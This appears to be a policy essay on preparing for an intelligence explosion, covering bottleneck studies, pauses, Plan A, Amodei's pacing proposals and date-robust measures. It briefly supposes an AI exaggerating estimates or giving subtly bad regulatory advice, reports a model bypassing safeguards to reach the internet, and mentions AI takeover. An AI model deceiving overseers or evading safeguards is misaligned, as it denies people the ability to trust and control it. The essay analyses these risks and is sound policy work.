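The case is strongest for the first few studies of physical bottlenecks. Denain and Ho could name only one public example, and we would presumably learn less from a tenth study of AI's energy supply than from the first. The work also suits chemists, mining engineers and factory planners, most of whom would not otherwise be working on AI safety. But neglected subjects aren't always valuable, and moving dozens of alignment researchers into this one would be hard to defend.

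Another option is to wait and let better AI do the analysis. AI already reduces the effort such work takes. Binder credits Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with help on all aspects of his project. He used Opus 4.8 to design the lightest workable plant for each step in making the solar system, then compared the results with industrial data. Most of the plants were between one and six times as light as their present-day counterparts, but the estimate for local transport was 19 times more favourable than trucking industry figures. Someone still has to make such comparisons and decide which number to believe.

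Suppose waiting a year would cut the cost of a study from $10 million to $1 million. If q is 0.02% and V is $1 trillion, having the answer in time is worth $200 million if the explosion comes early. Waiting saves $9 million, so it is the better choice if the chance that the delay makes the answer too late is below 4.5%. The AI Futures Project's forecasters would put that chance far above 4.5%, though a sceptic could reasonably put it below.

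Waiting makes most sense for decisions that governments can take quickly and reverse, and less sense for those that need years to pass a law or build a factory. Governments that wait may also have to rely on an AI's estimate of how long it will need people, and an AI that wanted to act without human permission would have a reason to exaggerate. Officials who already had an estimate made by humans would at least notice the difference.

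### Would a superintelligence make the estimates worthless?

Denain and Ho's minimum case only limits the longest time a superintelligence would need to build something. If AIs at the level of human experts could build it in three years, a superintelligence would need three years at most. But if they would need thirty, a superintelligence might still need only one. This is a problem for safety because governments most need to know the earliest date it could be built.

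Physics can sometimes set the other limit. Making a metal from its ore takes a minimum amount of energy, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. If every material in Binder's long-distance solar power system took only its minimum energy, the payback time would fall from about ten days to three. Greater intelligence could not shorten it further without changing the design. Solar fields also generate no power at night, however quickly robots build them.

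However, a superintelligence could choose a different design. Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days for nanotechnology that uses power where it is generated and so needs no long power lines. Estimates based on physical limits are therefore reliable for designs that researchers have thought of, but much less so for a whole technology. They can show that fast growth is possible, but can rarely rule it out.

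### Decisions that could change

A study has a better chance of being useful if it starts from a decision that someone actually faces.

| Decision | Result that could change it |
|---|---|
| Whether to restrict automated factories before or after AI can do all AI research | AI could do without human workers within two years of that point, rather than ten |
| Which equipment governments track, besides AI chips | One kind of machine or part limits the growth of robot production under most assumptions |
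| Whether to waive planning rules for AI-run industrial zones | Permits cause most of the delay, so waiving them would remove the main brake |
| What to stockpile against engineered diseases | AI could speed up the design of a pathogen far more than the production of protective equipment |

The timing of factory restrictions looks like the best thing to study first. Legislatures often need years to pass such rules, and Cotra and Lee's estimates of how long AI will depend on people differ so much that even a rough study could narrow the range. Keeping track of equipment is cheaper and easier to reverse than restricting factories, so a government could begin with a guess about which machines matter and correct it later.

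## What else should be prepared, when the date is so uncertain?

Other preparations, besides rules for automated factories, might also take longer than an early explosion would allow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude that people can leave only some of these problems to AI. They are responding to the argument that people need to prepare only by aligning superintelligence, because no other preparation will matter if it is misaligned, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than people could.

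### What can wait for better AI

Searching for new drugs can probably wait. If AI will soon find promising drugs much faster than chemists do, an extra chemist hired today makes a difference only until then. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should prepare now for a challenge if at least one of these is true:

1. It will arise before AI can help much with it.
2. It will arise later, but some way of dealing with it is available only before then.
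3. Work done now would bring AI help sooner, or get it to the people who need it.

A seizure of power by humans meets the first condition. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. More powerful AI couldn't restore the balance of power afterwards, because the same group would control it.

The second condition covers anything that depends on the pace of human institutions. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians stay in office for years. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the hundred years after 1925 compressed into ten. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response.

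It also covers deals that people will sign only while nobody knows who will win. America and China could each promise the loser a fifth of all power and resources. A guaranteed fifth has the same expected value as a one-in-five chance of everything, but a government that dreads ending up with nothing should prefer the guarantee. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. AI researchers could also agree now to refuse work for any company that crosses certain lines, but the threat will lose most of its force once AI can do their jobs.

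Government use of AI is an example of the third condition. In March 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best models. Changing the rules on secrecy and purchasing takes time, and officials need practice before they have to rely on AI advice in a crisis.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think most preparation for nanotechnology can wait, because they expect it to arrive late in the intelligence explosion. They would still like a few people to become experts in it, which fits the case for doing some research on physical bottlenecks.

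Their test depends more on the order of events than on the date, which helps when forecasts move by several years at a time. But it assumes that people will be able to trust AI's help when it comes. An AI like Agent-4 could give excellent advice on drug discovery but subtly bad advice on how to regulate AI. We can therefore safely leave fewer problems for later if we are less confident about alignment.

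### Pausing, and Plan A

In November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, to create more time. They argue that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself, so winning the race might not give America much of a lead.

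The AI Futures Project had already described such an agreement in *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and released in July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Plan A is a recommendation, whereas AI 2027 was a forecast. In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast*, Buteau reads it as an argument that governments need a treaty on computing power and can't rely on voluntary promises from companies.

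Plan A would delay superintelligence but not prevent an industrial explosion, so life would still change very quickly. A reader quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite severe limits on AI progress and robot production. At that rate, output doubles roughly every 16 months, about as fast as Binder thinks a fully automated economy could grow with present methods.

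The same reader admired the plan's detail but doubted its politics. The plan seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they must manage with China. The reader also thought it neglected an obvious alternative, a government takeover of the AI companies. A president who really believed in superintelligence might be unwilling to leave it in private hands, and nationalization could be a popular campaign promise. This is a serious gap, because a takeover would change who could sign a deal with China and who would control the AI afterwards.

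A pause could also make the eventual explosion faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that starting earlier would make an explosion more gradual, because finding better algorithms now leaves less room for sudden improvement later. By the same logic, a two-year pause in research would leave those algorithms undiscovered. If the stock of chips doubled every year during the pause, companies could then run four times as many AI researchers to look for them. A promise to stop training would not prevent this, but a treaty could if it limited the supply of chips as well as their use.

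### Pacing in practice

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something milder in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

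1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The governments were much less keen. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. However, the White House signed a voluntary accord with AI companies that recommended measures similar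 to embedded evaluators, and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said it had lost ground to competitors because of the pause.

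Anthropic went further after METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's progress. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, paused general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one of them. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

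Pausing releases does little to slow the software loop, but Anthropic's new waiting period applies to the loop itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve future models. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days.

At today's speeds, a 14-day wait makes almost no difference. Suppose the old model makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it twice as fast. A company that waits 14 days then loses about four days of ordinary progress, and one that waits 90 days loses 27. But if a new model would raise the multiplier from 25 to 50, as could happen in the middle of AI 2027's explosion, a company that waited 14 days would lose almost a year of ordinary progress. The rule is therefore more useful as a precedent than as a way to slow research now. It also needs a good definition of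 a new model, since a company that updated its AI every day, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, might never have to wait.

The training delay is more substantial. Amodei said that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. By these figures, the extra year or two he wanted in September would use up America's whole lead over China. Amodei hopes that export controls will hold China back. If they don't, a delay that long would require either China's cooperation or a willingness to let China catch up.

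Embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. This is separate from METR's eleven-week assessment, which began before Amodei made the commitment, according to Scripps News. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls the commitment excellent but complains that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei still rejects a complete pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. If Amodei would, he and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about what is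 politically possible; otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

The essay also proposes laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on self-improvement. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, but for now companies decide for themselves how much to slow down.

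### Should early dates count for more?

Someone who thinks an early intelligence explosion has a 25% chance might reasonably spend much more than 25% of their effort preparing for it. Few people will have had time to prepare if it comes early, so each person's work matters more in that case. A later explosion would give others years to do the work, probably with better information and better AI.

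A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an explosion will come in either two years or fifteen. In the early case, an average of 1,000 people work on preparation, for a total of 2,000 person-years. In the late case, the average is 5,000, for a total of 75,000. If every doubling of the total is equally valuable, an extra person-year is worth 37.5 times as much in the early case. Preparing for the early case is therefore better if its probability is above about 2.6%.

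However, the argument assumes that rushed work is as useful as patient work, and many projects can't finish in two years. If work for the early case is only a tenth as likely to succeed, the threshold rises to 21%, which is well above the sceptical estimate of 5% for an explosion before 2030 and just below the middle estimate of 24%. So early dates deserve extra weight, but mainly for projects that can produce something useful within months.

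### What a wrong date costs

Wasted effort is the smallest drawback of preparing early. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which you have to buy before a fire starts. They argue that much of it has little downside if the intelligence explosion never happens. This is true of training officials to use AI, but not of stopping a company's main product for a year.

Losing credibility could do more harm. In a hypothetical example, a campaign announcing an explosion in 2027 raises the chance of a good government response from 10% to 30% if the explosion does come early. If it doesn't, officials remember the false alarm, and the chance of a good response later falls from 60% to 50%. With a 25% chance of an early explosion, the campaign adds an average of 5 percentage points to the chance of a good response and takes away 7.5. It does more good than harm only if an early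 explosion is more than one-third likely. A forecaster who says "one chance in four before 2030" loses less credibility if no explosion comes by then, though the history of AI 2027's title suggests that people will remember only the year.

Governments that think they have very little time may also write bad rules. Zvi warns that a determined company could easily satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much, and says Anthropic already has one safety framework for Californian law and another that it actually follows. A rushed federal law could make matters worse if it stopped states from passing stricter ones. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

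Emergency powers may be the hardest thing to undo. If a government puts all advanced AI into one project to prevent a race, companies have less reason to cut corners on safety, but whoever runs the project becomes extraordinarily powerful. That concentration of power remains a problem even if the intelligence explosion turns out to be twenty years away.

This uncertainty is a large part of why Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies, prefer resilience. They would strengthen society's ability to absorb shocks and correct mistakes, and avoid drastic measures that make sense only if superintelligence is close. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* also recommends resilience in computer security, the economy and public institutions. It notes that models anyone can download help prevent a concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse.

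Resilience is a good choice for disasters that society can survive and learn from, but a poor defence against an AI takeover, which might leave no chance to correct mistakes. It also relies on institutions having time to react, and during an intelligence explosion they might have hours instead of weeks.

Governments can reduce many of these downsides by tying rules to events instead of dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A law could then require waiting periods and inspections once the trigger is met, and would impose little burden if that never happened. Such triggers are hard to measure, since even METR couldn't tell exactly how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A trigger will work only if outside evaluators can see the data and the law specifies what happens when they are unsure.

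### Measures for different dates

In July, Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* brought together 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other organizations to work backwards from two very different futures and look for actions worth taking in 2026 whichever one happened. The table applies the same idea to the date of an intelligence explosion, with "early" meaning before 2030. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and most measures would be of some use whether the explosion came early or late.

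| Measure | When it helps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the largest training runs now | Only if early | It buys useful time only if the next few models could be dangerous |
| Move safety researchers to the models companies will train in 2027 | Only if early | Much of the work may not apply to later designs |
| Require a 60- to 90-day wait before any new model does AI research | Only if early | A later start would be enough if the loop is still weak |
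| Educate new specialists from their first year at university | Only if late | Most would graduate after 2030 |
| Create an international inspection agency by treaty | Only if late | Negotiating the treaty and hiring staff could take years |
| Develop a safer replacement for language models | Only if late | Companies would probably automate research with existing designs first |
| Put outside evaluators inside AI companies | Both | They can detect an acceleration whenever it begins |
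| Protect models from theft and fix security faults | Both | Theft and hacking are already risks |
| Let civil servants use secure AI and train them to check its advice | Both | They need the practice before a crisis |
| Stockpile protective equipment and watch for new pathogens | Both | This also helps against natural pandemics |
| Pass laws with a measured trigger | Both | They cost little until the trigger |
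| Agree with rivals to share power and benefits | Both | Nobody will sign once the winner is clear |

Measures that help whether an intelligence explosion comes early or late should come first, because they don't depend on settling the date. Next, it makes sense to add measures that help only if it comes early, provided they are easy to reverse. For example, a company can end a six-week training delay at any time, but a government can't easily break up a national AI project. Measures that help only if it comes late still deserve some money, because the middle estimate gives a 76% chance that no explosion begins before 2030.

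Zvi argues that an overall plan is bad if it assumes we have until after 2027, because superintelligence might arrive that year. He thinks a plan is also bad if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

Plan A fails the first half of this check by its authors' own forecasts. They wrote it for a world where superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but four months later they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A pause on its own could fail the second half if political support ran out before anyone had agreed what should follow. Lifland and colleagues now want the pause first and the treaty afterwards, so their proposal depends on companies keeping to the pause until the negotiations end.
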